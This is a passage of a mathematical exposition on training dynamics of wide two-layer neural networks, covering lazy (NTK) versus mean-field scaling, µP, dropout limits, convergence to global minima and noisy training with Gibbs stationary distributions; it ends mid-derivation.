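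The output follows the equation already derived for the mean-field case, with the same kernel Mₜ(x, x′), the average of ∇φ(x; θᵢ) · ∇φ(x′; θᵢ) over the neurons. This kernel is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Under the √N scaling the neurons hardly move, so Mₜ keeps its initial value instead of evolving as it does under mean-field scaling. In a very wide layer, this initial value is deterministic by the law of large numbers. Jacot and colleagues proved both results for fully connected networks of any depth with smooth activation functions, over any fixed training time.

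With a constant kernel and squared loss, the equation is linear in f and has an explicit solution. The error along each eigenfunction of the kernel decays as e^(−2λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. Training therefore fits the components with large eigenvalues first, which Jacot and colleagues offer as a reason for stopping early, before the network fits noise.

Expanding f in its parameters around their random initial values also shows the linearity. The second-order term is a sum of N contributions, each of order (1/√N) · (1/√N)², so the sum is of order 1/√N and vanishes as the width N grows. What remains is linear in the parameters, though not in x. Under mean-field scaling, the same term is of order N · (1/N) · 1 = 1, so the linear approximation fails.

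### Why lazy networks agree

In the example solved by hand above, each neuron outputs θᵢx and the target is 2x. Under the √N scaling, the network's slope is S = (1/√N) Σᵢ θᵢ. It obeys dS/dt = 2(2 − S), as the average m did before, and the trained network again computes 2x. But each neuron moves by only (2 − S₀)/√N, where S₀ is the initial slope. For 10,000 neurons this is about 0.02, compared with about 2 under mean-field scaling.

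The average of θ², which determines the feature kernel in this example, rises from 1 to 5 under mean-field scaling. Under the √N scaling it changes by (4 − S₀²)/N, which in nearly every run is at most 0.0004. Two networks trained this way from different random starts will have nearly the same average, as they did before training. Their features agree because both layers are still, in effect, untrained samples from ρ₀. Any test of whether two runs learned the same features therefore needs untrained networks as a baseline.

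However, lazy networks trained from different random initializations can learn different functions, even at infinite width. Training removes the random initial function at the training inputs, but generally removes only part of it at other inputs.

### Laziness as a matter of output scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the lazy regime its name and argued that width is not its real cause. Let h(w) be the output of any smooth model with parameters w. A gradient step lowers the loss and also changes the derivative of h. Training is lazy if the loss falls by a large fraction while the derivative hardly changes. For the squared loss and target y*, this is the case when

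κ = ‖h(w₀) − y*‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is small, where Dh and D²h are the first and second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Multiplying the output by a factor α multiplies D²h by α and the denominator by α², so κ falls as 1/α, provided the initial output stays bounded. One can ensure that by subtracting it. The parameters then move by an amount of order 1/α over a fixed training time, and their path departs from that of the linearized model only by order 1/α².

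Chizat and colleagues studied a hidden layer whose output is α(N) Σᵢ φ(x; θᵢ), with contributions that average zero at initialization. They found that κ is at most of order 1/√N + 1/(N α(N)). Both terms vanish as the layer widens if α(N) = 1/√N, but the second stays at 1 under mean-field scaling, where α(N) = 1/N. Any factor that shrinks more slowly than 1/N leads to lazy training, so mean-field scaling is the critical case.

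A network of 20 ReLU neurons can also be lazy. Chizat and colleagues trained one on 15 points in two dimensions, labelled by a "teacher" network with three neurons. They varied the size of the initial weights, because increasing it in a ReLU network without bias terms has the same effect as increasing the output scale. The neurons moved to the teacher's directions when the initial weights were small, but hardly moved when the weights were large, even though the network still fitted the points. In 100 dimensions, the test error rose with the size of the initial weights. In another experiment in 100 dimensions, the test error grew with width for networks scaled by 1/√N but stayed close to zero for those scaled by 1/N.

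They also trained widened convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A standard VGG-11 network classified 89.7 per cent of the test images correctly, while a version with its output scaled up by 10⁷ classified only 61.7 per cent correctly. The figures for a ResNet were 91.0 and 56.7 per cent. This is good evidence that the standard networks were not lazy. It is weaker evidence against fixed features in general, because the lazy networks also reached only 61.0 and 55.0 per cent on their training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure of optimization to a badly conditioned linear problem. Other methods with fixed features scored 82.3 and 84.2 per cent.

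### Both regimes in one equation

Mei and colleagues showed in 2019 that the mean-field equation also contains the kernel limit. Suppose N is infinite and the output of a mean-field network is multiplied by a factor α. Each neuron's velocity is then proportional to α, and the kernel that drives the output is proportional to α². The error falls substantially within a time of order 1/α², during which the neurons move only by about 1/α. In this first phase, training amounts to kernel ridge regression, a standard linear method, with a kernel determined by ρ₀. If training continues for much longer, the neurons move appreciably and the kernel changes with them. Mei and colleagues contrasted this with an earlier account that attributed the difference between the two regimes to the initial output weights. With a suitable initial scale, the same network shows kernel behaviour first and mean-field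 behaviour later.

Dividing the output by √N corresponds to α = √N. With 10,000 neurons, one unit of training time under this scaling equals 1/10,000 of a unit of mean-field time. As N grows, a fixed training time covers a smaller and smaller part of the mean-field evolution, and in the limit it covers only the first instant.

### A classification of scalings

The factors 1/√N and 1/N are two choices among many, since one can also scale the initial weights and the learning rate with width. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) classify all choices in which these scalings are powers of N. They write the weights of layer l as N^(−aₗ) times trainable numbers, initialize those numbers randomly with standard deviation N^(−bₗ), and set the learning rate proportional to N^(−c). They exclude unstable choices, under which activations or outputs grow without bound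 as N increases, and trivial ones, under which the function never changes.

The outcome depends on one exponent r, defined so that the last hidden layer's activations change by order N^(−r) during training. For one hidden layer their formula reduces to

r = c + 2a₁ + min(a₂ + b₂, 2a₂ + c).

The learning rate contributes c. The factor N^(−a₁) enters twice, once in the gradient and once when it multiplies the trainable numbers to give the weights. The minimum gives the size of the output weights, through which the error reaches the hidden layer. Their initial size has exponent a₂ + b₂, and the part they acquire in training has exponent 2a₂ + c.

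Yang and Hu proved that every stable, non-trivial scaling falls into one of two classes, a result they call the dynamical dichotomy. If r = 0, the features and the feature kernel both change in the limit. If r > 0, both stay as they were at the start, and the output follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel. The table applies this result to three scalings of a network with one hidden layer whose initial parameters are of order 1.

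| Output divided by | Learning rate multiplied by | r | Initial output at N = 10,000 | Movement of a neuron at N = 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √N | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.01 | fixed kernel |
| N^(3/4) | √N | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | fixed kernel |
| N | N | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | feature learning |

The middle row shows that the dichotomy applies to the infinite-width limit. A movement of 0.1 may matter in a real network, and it shrinks to 0.01 only at a width of 100 million. Finite-width networks lie on a continuum between the two classes, and Huang and Deng, in their 2026 review, describe the transition between them as a crossover that is sharp only in some models. The theorem also assumes that training time does not grow with width. Yang and Hu mention a toy model that leaves the kernel regime after a time of order log N if the learning rate is large.

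Under the √N scaling, a learning rate high enough to produce feature learning would make the output change by an amount that grows with width. Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning*, a plain-language account of the paper, explains why. At the random start, weights and activations are independent, so a sum of N of their products largely cancels and is only of order √N. Updates make the weights correlate with the activations, and the sum becomes of order N. If 10,000 neurons each moved by order 1, an output divided by √N would therefore change by about 100.

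The proof of the dichotomy covers tanh and smooth approximations of the ReLU. The dichotomy fails for a linear network in which only the first layer learns, such as the example with neurons θᵢx. Under mean-field scaling, that network's feature kernel grows fivefold, but its output still obeys a linear equation with a fixed tangent kernel.

The classification also implies that every feature-learning limit starts from an output of zero and then follows a deterministic path. Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Microsoft Research, pointed out that this is a practical problem for methods that estimate a model's uncertainty from the disagreement between random starts, because in these limits all starts give the same result.

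### Maximal update parametrization

By default, common software draws a layer's weights with variance equal to one over its number of inputs and uses the same learning rate for every layer. Yang and Hu showed that this standard scaling is unstable unless the learning rate shrinks as 1/N, and that with such a learning rate it leads to a fixed kernel. Finite networks with the standard scaling can still learn features, but this feature learning disappears as they widen.

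Their alternative, the maximal update parametrization or µP, sets c = 0 and b = 1/2 for every layer, with a = −1/2 for the first layer, a = 0 for the layers between and a = 1/2 for the output layer. It is the only stable scaling under which the updates of every layer have the largest possible effect and the initial output weights also keep theirs. (Its limits for deeper networks need more elaborate mathematics.)

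With one hidden layer, µP is mean-field scaling in different notation. The first-layer weights are √N times numbers of size 1/√N, so they start at order 1. The output weights are 1/√N times numbers of the same size, so they start at order 1/N, as aᵢ/N does when aᵢ is of order 1. Each factor enters the update twice, so µP multiplies the ordinary gradient step by N for the first layer and by 1/N for the output weights. Mean-field scaling gives the same updates through its learning rate of N and the factor 1/N in the output. Yang and Hu's limit for this case is the mean-field limit with discrete training steps instead of continuous time.

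They tested the limit on Word2Vec, a 2013 method that learns a vector for each word by predicting words from their neighbours. The network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, so they could compute the infinite-width limit exactly. The test questions were analogies such as "what is to 'queen' as 'man' is to 'woman'?". The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on text8, a 100-million-character extract from Wikipedia, and on the larger extract fil9.

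| Training text | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | µP limit | NTK limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58 | 42.56 | 43.31 | 0.0 |
| fil9 | 54.24 | 55.69 | 56.45 | 0.0 |

In the NTK limit the word vectors stay random, so the network in effect picks an answer at random from a vocabulary of 71,291 words for text8 and 142,276 for fil9. The finite networks' analogy scores approach the µP limit's score from below. These scores depend only on inner products between word vectors (the feature kernel), so the experiment gives evidence about learned features and not just the network's outputs. But different kernels can produce similar scores, and rotating the hidden layer would leave every score unchanged, so the scores provide no evidence about individual neurons.

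### Dropout and the choice of limit

Later work found that the limit also depends on how other training settings scale with width. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) studies dropout, which switches off a random subset of neurons at each training step. Each neuron stays on with probability q, the keep rate, and dropout multiplies the active neurons' contributions by 1/q to compensate. The output keeps its factor 1/N throughout.

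Two quantities determine the limit. One is ε/q, where ε is the step size. It is the size of the step that an active neuron takes, and also the average time between two updates of the same neuron. The other is Nq, the average number of neurons active at each step. Chizat and colleagues distinguish five non-degenerate cases:

| Step size ε | ε/q | Active neurons Nq | Limit as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
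| stays fixed | stays positive | grows | at each step, a fraction q of the neurons jumps |
| goes to 0 | goes to 0 | grows | the usual mean-field limit, without any effect of dropout |
| goes to 0 | goes to 0 | stays finite | the mean-field limit with a penalty on large contributions |
| goes to 0 | stays positive | grows | each neuron jumps at random times |
| goes to 0 | stays positive | stays finite | unproved, with a conjectured equation |

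Earlier theory had explained dropout mainly by the penalty. The penalty remains only in the third and fifth cases, which require step sizes of order 1/N or smaller, too small to be practical for large networks. In the two jump limits without a penalty, dropout is equivalent to computing the gradient with all neurons active and then discarding the updates of a random subset. When Chizat and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 4,000 neurons to distinguish two classes of MNIST digits, this simpler procedure almost matched ordinary dropout. The theorem assumes the squared loss and bounded contributions, so it does not cover that experiment.

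In the jump limits, each neuron updates at its own random times, so two neurons that start with the same parameters can end up with different ones, even at infinite width. The distribution of neurons and the network's output still evolve deterministically in all four proved cases, so two random initializations of the network should produce the same distribution.

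## From 2018: whether the distribution converges, and to which minimum

The initial distribution ρ₀ determines the path of the neuron distribution ρₜ, and the risk never rises along it. But ρₜ may converge to a distribution whose risk is far above the lowest possible, or it may not converge at all. The theorems on the mean-field limit hold for a fixed training time T, so they do not show which features a network has once training is complete.

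### Why convexity is not enough

For a convex loss, mixing a little of a better distribution into ρ always lowers the risk. But gradient descent only moves existing neurons, so it can stay at ρ even though mixtures arbitrarily close to ρ have lower risk.

Comparing the condition for a global minimum with the condition for a stationary distribution makes this precise. Take a small fraction ε of the mass, drawn evenly from all neurons, and put it at a single point θ. To first order in ε, the risk changes by

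2ε [Ψ(θ; ρ) − ∫ Ψ(θ′; ρ) dρ(θ′)],

where Ψ is the landscape on which the neurons move downhill. At a global minimum this change cannot be negative for any θ, so Ψ is nowhere lower than its average over the neurons. Every neuron then sits at a lowest point of Ψ. Because the risk is convex, the converse also holds: Mei and colleagues proved that a distribution with this property is a global minimum. A stationary distribution, at which training stops, only needs ∇Ψ = 0 at every neuron. Its neurons may sit at local minima of Ψ, on ridges or at saddle points.

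The gap between the conditions is easiest to see when the output weights are trainable. Then Ψ(a, w, b) = a C(w, b), where

C(w, b) = E[(f(x) − y) s(w·x + b)]

is the correlation between the network's error and a hidden neuron with parameters (w, b). As a function of a, this is a straight line through zero, which has a lowest point only if its slope is zero. At a global minimum, C is therefore zero for every possible hidden neuron. At a stationary distribution, C has to be zero only for the hidden neurons that the network already has. If some absent neuron would correlate with the error, adding it would lower the risk, but gradient descent has no way to add it.

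In the extreme case where all parameters start at zero, a ReLU network outputs zero and never changes, whatever the data, because all its gradients are zero. Width does not help if the neurons are not diverse. If a network of 5,000 neurons starts as 1,000 copies each of five neurons, the copies stay identical under exact gradient descent, so the network can't reach a minimum that requires six different neurons.

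### A wide network that fails

Mei and colleagues built a task on which a network of 800 neurons fails or succeeds depending on its initial scale. The inputs have 320 dimensions and come from two Gaussian classes with mean zero and standard deviations 1.5 and 0.5, labelled +1 and −1. Each neuron outputs s(w·x), with no output weight or constant. The activation function s equals −2.5 for negative arguments, falls to −4 at 0.5, rises to 7.5 at 1.5 and stays there.

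The dip between 0 and 1.5 can trap the weights at zero. If all weights are zero, every neuron outputs −2.5, and so does the network. This is too low for both classes, and the risk is (3.5² + 1.5²)/2 = 7.25, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zero. The neurons would have to raise their outputs to reduce the risk, but a neuron whose weight vector grows slightly enters the dip for half of the inputs. This lowers its average output, so the gradient pushes it back to zero.

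The initial weights were Gaussian, with lengths |w| close to 0.1 in one run and 0.4 in the other. At length 0.1, fewer than one in a thousand inputs from the wider class give a weighted sum above 0.5, where s begins to rise, compared with about a fifth at length 0.4. In the first run, the weights shrank almost to zero and the network misclassified half of the inputs, no better than guessing. In the second, the weights grew and the risk became small. The mean-field equation reproduced both outcomes. The experiment had only one run per scale, but the agreement with the equation suggests that other random starts at the same scale would end the same way, so two wide networks can have similar features because training failed in both.

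Mei and colleagues had used a stability theorem to help choose the activation function. In the theorem, Ψ is computed with all neurons at one stationary point θ*. If this Ψ curves upwards in every direction at θ*, any distribution that starts close enough to θ* collapses onto it exponentially fast, even if the risk there is high.

They proved that the same kind of task has no such trap in high dimension when the activation is the increasing function from their other experiments. The result requires the initial lengths to have a bounded density and the initial risk to be below 1. Stochastic gradient descent then comes within any chosen margin of the lowest possible risk. The number of examples it needs is proportional to the input dimension d and independent of the width N, as long as N is at least a multiple of d. The proof relies on the rotational symmetry of the data and does not determine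 how the training time grows as the margin shrinks.

### The escape argument

Chizat and Bach found general conditions that exclude bad limits. The first is homogeneity. Doubling all the parameters of a ReLU neuron doubles both its output weight and its hidden activation, so its contribution to the output becomes four times as large. The landscape Ψ scales in the same way, Ψ(λθ) = λ²Ψ(θ) for positive λ, and differentiating with respect to λ gives θ·∇Ψ = 2Ψ. Since a neuron moves at velocity −2∇Ψ, its squared length changes at the rate

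d|θ|²/dt = −4 θ·∇Ψ = −8 Ψ(θ; ρₜ).

A neuron at a place where Ψ is negative therefore grows.

The other condition is that the support of ρ₀, the set of points where the initial distribution has mass, separates a small sphere around the origin of parameter space from a larger one, meaning that every continuous path between the spheres crosses the support. A uniform distribution on a sphere between the two satisfies this condition, but no finite set of neurons does, because a path can go around isolated points.

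Now suppose that ρₜ converges to a distribution ρ∞ that is not a global minimum. The argument leads to a contradiction in four steps.

1. Ψ(θ; ρ∞) is zero at the neurons of ρ∞, but negative for some other θ. For a small η > 0, let K be the set of directions in which Ψ, evaluated at length 1, is at most −η.
2. Once ρₜ is close to ρ∞, its landscape is close too. Neurons at the edge of K then move inwards, because Ψ is lower inside, and no neuron leaves K.
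3. Within K, Ψ at length 1 is still below −η/2, so each neuron's squared length grows at a rate of at least 4η|θ|². Its length grows at least as fast as e^(2ηt).
4. If K contains any mass at all, the contribution of these neurons grows exponentially and drives ρₜ away from ρ∞, which contradicts the assumption that it converges there.

The condition on ρ₀ ensures that K contains some mass. The initial support crosses every ray from the origin. Because the flow is continuous in the starting position, it can stretch and fold the support but not tear it, so the support still crosses every ray at any finite time. The amount of mass in K hardly matters, since even a billionth of the total grows exponentially.

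Sigmoid neurons need a different version because their hidden activations are bounded and their output scales only with the output weight. In this version, all output weights can start at zero, as long as the initial distribution of the hidden parameters (w, b) covers the whole space. In a region where adding a neuron would reduce the error, the output weights grow at least linearly instead of exponentially, which is still enough to rule out a bad limit.

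The theorem shows that if the neuron distribution converges in Wasserstein distance, its limit is a global minimum. For some smooth functions of finitely many variables, a gradient path can stay in a bounded region without ever converging. Chizat and Bach considered such behaviour unlikely in their setting but could not exclude it. They also needed a Sard-type condition, which provides a level −η at which the edge of K is smooth. When these conditions hold, the risk of a network of width N approaches the global minimum as N and t go to infinity, in either order.

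The theorem does not quite cover the standard ReLU network, because the gradient of a s(w·x + b) jumps at points where w and b are zero but a is not, so the flow is not well defined there. Chizat and Bach instead proved their result for a modified network in which each weight is the signed square of a trainable number and the output signs are fixed. This network can represent the same functions, but its neurons follow different paths during training.

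### How many neurons are enough

The theorem gives no width at which a finite network succeeds, so Chizat and Bach tested small ones by training ordinary ReLU networks on the outputs of a target network with four neurons. Training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and 100. In a signal-processing problem of the same form, recovering five spikes from a blurred signal, training failed with 6 particles and succeeded with 10 and 100.

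They then used targets with 20 neurons and 100-dimensional inputs, with either ReLU or sigmoid activations. Gradient descent on all parameters usually needed only slightly more neurons than the target had. They compared it with a method that fixes the hidden neurons at their initial values and optimizes only the output weights. This problem is convex, so it has no bad local minima, but the method did far worse because the number of fixed neurons needed to cover parameter space grows exponentially with the dimension.

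The escape argument helps explain these results. A finite network that approaches a bad stationary point can still escape if at least one of its neurons lies in K. Five neurons can easily all fall outside K, which is less likely with a hundred. But the experiments are small, and their targets were networks with few neurons, which favours the method. The experiments also measured only the loss, not whether separate runs arrived at the same neurons.

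### From the substitute to real ReLU networks

Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-Layer ReLU-Networks*, extended the result to ordinary ReLU networks. The proof uses a quantity that each neuron conserves during training,

|w|² + b² − a².

The ReLU satisfies s(z) = z s′(z), so for each neuron with output weight a and hidden parameters (w, b), both a² and |w|² + b² change at the rate −4Ψ. Their difference therefore stays constant. If a² ≤ |w|² + b² for every neuron at the start, this remains true throughout training, and no neuron reaches the points where the gradient jumps.

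Wojtowytsch also weakened the convergence assumption, requiring only the landscape Ψ to converge, not the neuron distribution itself. Ψ always has at least one limit along some sequence of times. The risk approaches its lowest possible value exactly when there is only one such limit, which is then zero everywhere. The main step compares two growth rates for the average squared length of the neurons. This average can grow only more slowly than t, because the total fall in risk bounds how far neurons can move, but the escape argument would make it grow exponentially if Ψ converged to anything other than zero.

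This version allows for targets that no neuron distribution reproduces exactly. The risk can approach its infimum while some neurons grow without bound, so the features never settle. The risk can also fall extremely slowly. For general Lipschitz targets in d dimensions, Wojtowytsch cites a result that gradient flow cannot reduce the squared error faster than t^(−4/(d−2)). In 42 dimensions the exponent is −0.1, and at that rate training must run about a thousand times as long to halve the error.

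The theorem still requires that the data not concentrate near any flat surface in input space. This rules out a finite training set, so the theorem concerns the population risk. The version with a unique limit also needs a Sard-type condition. Wojtowytsch verified this condition in two dimensions and found that it may fail in some cases in eight or more dimensions.

### Smooth activations and attention heads

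Many current networks use activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, smooth relatives of the ReLU that are close to zero for very negative inputs z and close to z for large positive ones. They are not exactly homogeneous, so Chizat and Bach's argument does not apply directly. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, extend it to these functions and to a layer of attention heads, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a text. The number of heads there takes the place of the width.

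They identify what the argument needs, a set of parameters they call an escape region. This set has an interior, and whenever the distribution stays close to a given bad limit, the potential stays below a fixed negative number along the path of every neuron that starts in the set. The output weights of these neurons then grow without bound, so the distribution cannot converge to that limit. If every distribution that is not a global minimum has an escape region, and ρ₀ has some mass everywhere, any limit of training is a global minimum. This allows a Gaussian initial distribution, whereas the earlier theorem required the initial parameters to lie within a bounded region.

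With several outputs, a neuron has a vector of output weights instead of a single number. A single output weight that grows in size keeps its sign, and the sign fixes which way the hidden parameters move. A vector can grow and turn at the same time, and by turning it may lead the hidden parameters out of the region. Petit and colleagues handle this in two ways:

- For GELU and SiLU, they place the escape region far from the origin, where these functions are nearly homogeneous. Their proof requires the data to have a density, so it does not cover a finite training set.
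- For a broader class of smooth functions, they build a tube around a curve or surface of hidden parameters that attracts nearby neurons. This also works for finite data sets, but it needs a non-degeneracy condition: the correlation between the error and a hidden neuron must have a clear local maximum in size.

They also corrected Chizat and Bach's proof of a proposition on bounded activations by adding an assumption that holds in the usual examples. All these results still assume convergence in Wasserstein distance, and they cover a single layer of heads, not a whole transformer.

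### How fast the distribution converges

A convergence rate would remove this condition, since it proves convergence and says how long it takes. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, obtain rates when the target is itself an infinite network with some neuron distribution ν. With the squared loss, the risk is then

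R(ρ) = ∫∫ U(θ, θ′) d(ρ − ν)(θ) d(ρ − ν)(θ′).

This resembles the energy of a cloud of positive charges ρ on a fixed negative background ν. The charges repel each other and the background attracts them. How fast the charges settle depends on how smooth the interaction U is at short distances.

Their main model replaces parameter space by a d-dimensional torus, a box whose opposite sides are joined, and U by a family of interactions with a smoothness parameter s ≥ 1 (unrelated to the activation function). The case s = 1 is the Coulomb force of electrostatics. If the densities of ρ₀ and ν are bounded and at least α > 0 everywhere, the distance to the target satisfies

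W₂(ρₜ, ν) ≤ C e^(−αt),

with a constant C that depends on α and on the initial discrepancy. For α = 1/2 the bound halves every 1.4 units of time. This convergence is global: the start need not be close to the target. The lower bound on ρ₀ turns out to be unnecessary, because regions without charge fill up exponentially fast. The lower bound on ν does seem to be necessary, according to their numerical experiments.

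For s > 1 the rate is polynomial, and the theorem is local, so it applies only if ρ₀ is already close to ν. The difference between ρₜ and ν is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and near a uniform target a wave of frequency k decays at the rate (2π|k|)^(−2(s−1)). For s = 1 all waves decay at the same rate, so the total falls exponentially. Convergence is slower for s > 1 because the decay rate approaches zero as the frequency grows, so fine details take longer to learn than coarse ones. ReLU neurons correspond to s = (d + 3)/2, for which doubling the frequency divides the rate by 2^(d+1). With d = 3, structure twice as fine takes 16 times as long to learn.

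Chizat and colleagues extend the method to ReLU networks by describing each neuron through its direction and its mass. Neurons move over the sphere of directions while the mass in each direction grows or shrinks. Near the target, they again prove convergence at an explicit polynomial rate. Before this result, nobody had proved that these noiseless ReLU dynamics converge, even close to the target and without a rate.

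The restriction to nearby starts may be unavoidable. Other researchers had constructed finite ReLU networks at strict local minima of the population risk. Because the flow is stable, an infinite network whose initial density is tightly concentrated around such a configuration must stay near it for a long time, so no single convergence rate can hold for all starts. This is compatible with the escape theorem, which sets no limit on how long an escape takes. This obstacle does not arise in the Coulomb case, because Earnshaw's theorem in electrostatics rules out stable resting positions for point charges.

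### Many neuron distributions for one function

In the Coulomb model, only ρ = ν has zero risk, so a distribution that reaches the minimum must be ν, whereas in a ReLU network many distributions have the same risk. Wojtowytsch calls the minimizer "highly non-unique" and attributes this partly to the identity s(z) − s(−z) = z, where s is the ReLU function.

Take three directions u₁, u₂ and u₃ in the plane, 120 degrees apart, so that they sum to zero. Applying the identity to each uⱼ·x and adding up gives

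Σⱼ s(uⱼ·x) − Σⱼ s(−uⱼ·x) = (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)·x = 0.

With all output weights equal to one, three neurons pointing along u₁, u₂ and u₃ therefore compute the same function as three pointing along −u₁, −u₂ and −u₃, although the two networks share no neurons. For the input x = u₁, the first network has one active neuron with activation 1, and the second has two with activation 1/2 each. The activations sum to 1 in both networks, but the diagonal entry of the feature kernel is 1/3 for the first and 1/6 for the second.

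Pooling the two networks in any proportion gives the same function, so there is a continuous family of minima. All of them have the same average squared parameter length, so a preference for small weights would not favor any one of them, but the initial distribution can determine which one the flow reaches. If the data and ρ₀ are unchanged by reflection through the origin, the flow preserves this symmetry, and the only member of the family it can reach is the equal mixture.

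Two infinitely wide networks with the same ρ₀ will therefore still agree, as in the 2018 shift example, where every start reached the target but kept its initial shape. At finite width, random initialization slightly breaks the symmetry, so one network may have a few more neurons on one triangle while a second network has a few more on the other triangle. The risk is the same along the whole family, so its gradient doesn't correct the difference.

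### What training keeps from the start

Training conserves |w|² + b² − a² for every ReLU neuron, so the distribution of this quantity over the layer stays as it was in ρ₀. If two initial distributions differ in how this quantity is distributed, they cannot lead to the same final neuron distribution, even if both runs reach a global minimum. A linear network, where s(z) = z, has more conserved quantities. Without the constants bᵢ, training conserves wᵢ·wⱼ − aᵢaⱼ for every pair of neurons i and j, because both products change at the same rate.

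One linear network is simple enough to solve completely. Let x have one dimension and variance 1, let each neuron contribute aᵢwᵢx, and let the target be 2x. If m is the average of aᵢwᵢ, each neuron obeys

da/dt = 2(2 − m) w and dw/dt = 2(2 − m) a.

The sum a + w grows by a common factor e^G, and the difference a − w shrinks by e^(−G), so their product a² − w² stays constant. If all a and w start independent with mean zero and variance σ², then m = σ² sinh(2G) and the average of w² is σ² cosh(2G). Training stops at m = 2, where the average of w² is √(σ⁴ + 4).

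| Initial standard deviation σ | Average of w² at the start | Average of w² at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 9 | 9.22 |

All three networks compute 2x exactly. From a large start, the features hardly change, as in the lazy regime. From a small start, the averages of w² and a² both end near 2. This is the smallest value their mean can have, since the average of aw cannot exceed the average of (a² + w²)/2. Gradient descent thus finds the minimum with the smallest weights without any penalty on large weights, an effect known as implicit bias.

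The feature kernel of this network is xx′ times the average of w². For small initial weights, it depends only on the target, not on the shape of ρ₀. The neurons end up close to the line a = w, spread along it in the same way as a + w was at initialization, so Gaussian and uniform initializations give different neuron distributions with the same kernel.

With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))) for labels y = ±1, the neuron distribution may have no limit. If a network can classify all training examples correctly, scaling up its output always lowers the loss, so the weights grow forever and only the rescaled distribution can converge. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) shows that if the rescaled distribution converges, an infinitely wide network with homogeneous neurons maximizes the margin, the smallest value of y f(x) over the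 training examples, among all networks with the same average squared parameter length. If only the output weights learn, training instead maximizes the margin under a norm defined by a fixed kernel. When the classes differ only along a few directions of the input, training both layers can give a much larger margin, because hidden neurons can turn towards these directions. The margin still depends only on the function and the size of the weights, so it would be the same for the two triangles of neurons above.

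## From 2018: training with noise and a limit that does not depend on the start

Gradient descent without noise leaves traces of the initial distribution ρ₀ in the trained neurons. In the example with target 2x, the neurons keep the whole shape of ρ₀, and every ReLU neuron conserves |w|² + b² − a². Adding a little random noise at every training step can erase these traces. Mei and colleagues studied training with and without noise in 2018, and for noisy training they proved in general that the neuron distribution converges to the same limit from almost every ρ₀. This limit is slightly off the minimum of the risk, and training can take extremely long to reach it.

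### The noisy update

The update of neuron i on an example (x, y) becomes

θᵢ ← (1 − 2λε) θᵢ + 2ε (y − f(x)) ∇φ(x; θᵢ) + √(4ε/β) gᵢ,

where φ(x; θ) is again the contribution of one neuron and ε is the step size. The factor 1 − 2λε pulls every parameter towards zero, which practitioners call weight decay. The vector gᵢ holds fresh standard Gaussian numbers for every neuron and every step. In physical terms 1/β is a temperature, so a large β means weak noise.

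The kicks scale with √ε because independent kicks partly cancel. With ε = 0.0001 and β = 100, a single kick has a standard deviation of 0.002 in each parameter. Over one unit of training time, which contains 10,000 steps, the kicks add up to about 0.2. This total stays the same as the steps shrink, but the randomness from training on single examples vanishes, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent does not supply this noise by itself.

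In the limit of infinite width and small steps, the neuron distribution follows

∂ρₜ/∂t = 2 ∇·(ρₜ ∇Ψ_λ(θ; ρₜ)) + (2/β) Δρₜ, with Ψ_λ(θ; ρ) = Ψ(θ; ρ) + (λ/2)|θ|².

The Laplacian Δρₜ describes diffusion, as in the heat equation. Each neuron now follows a random path, but the distribution still evolves deterministically because the noise is independent across neurons and averages out. The 2018 bound on the gap between a finite network and its limit also holds for noisy training, and it still grows exponentially in time.

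### Free energy and the Gibbs form

The new equation is again a Wasserstein gradient flow. Instead of the risk, it lowers the free energy

F(ρ) = ½R(ρ) + (λ/2) ∫ |θ|² dρ(θ) − (1/β) Ent(ρ), where Ent(ρ) = −∫ ρ log ρ dθ.

The entropy Ent(ρ) is large for a distribution that spreads widely and minus infinity for one that sits on isolated points. Along the flow, F falls at the rate

2 ∫ |∇(Ψ_λ + (1/β) log ρₜ)|² dρₜ.

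At a stationary distribution this rate is zero, so the gradient inside the integral vanishes wherever there are neurons. Diffusion puts some mass in every region of parameter space, so the gradient vanishes everywhere and Ψ_λ + (1/β) log ρ is a constant. Solving for the density gives

ρ*(θ) = (1/Z) exp(−β Ψ_λ(θ; ρ*)),

where Z makes the total mass equal to one. Physicists know this as a Gibbs distribution: neurons are common where the landscape is low and exponentially rare where it is high. The equation is self-consistent, since the landscape on the right-hand side depends on ρ* itself. It also explains the weight decay. If V and U are bounded, the exponential without the term (λ/2)|θ|² does not decay at large distances, and no Z can normalize it.

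Only one distribution satisfies this equation. The risk is convex in ρ, the weight penalty is linear and the negative entropy is strictly convex, so F is strictly convex and has at most one minimum. A distribution minimizes F exactly when Ψ_λ + (1/β) log ρ is constant everywhere. Without noise, training can stop at a bad distribution because some useful hidden neuron is absent and gradient descent cannot add it. Noise prevents this by keeping every kind of neuron present in some proportion.

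The entropy also breaks ties between networks that compute the same function, such as the two opposite triangles of ReLU neurons and their mixtures. Blurring both triangles with the same symmetric noise keeps their functions and average squared lengths equal to each other, but the half-and-half mixture has the highest entropy and therefore the lowest free energy in this family.

### The example with noise

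In the example with neurons θᵢx and target 2x, the landscape is now Ψ_λ = (m − 2)θ + (λ/2)θ², where m is the average of the θᵢ. The Gibbs distribution of a quadratic landscape is Gaussian, here with mean (2 − m)/λ and variance 1/(βλ). Self-consistency requires m to equal this mean, so m = 2/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.1 and β = 100, training from any start leads to a Gaussian with mean 2/1.1 ≈ 1.82 and variance 0.1.

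On the way there, the mean and the variance v of the neurons obey

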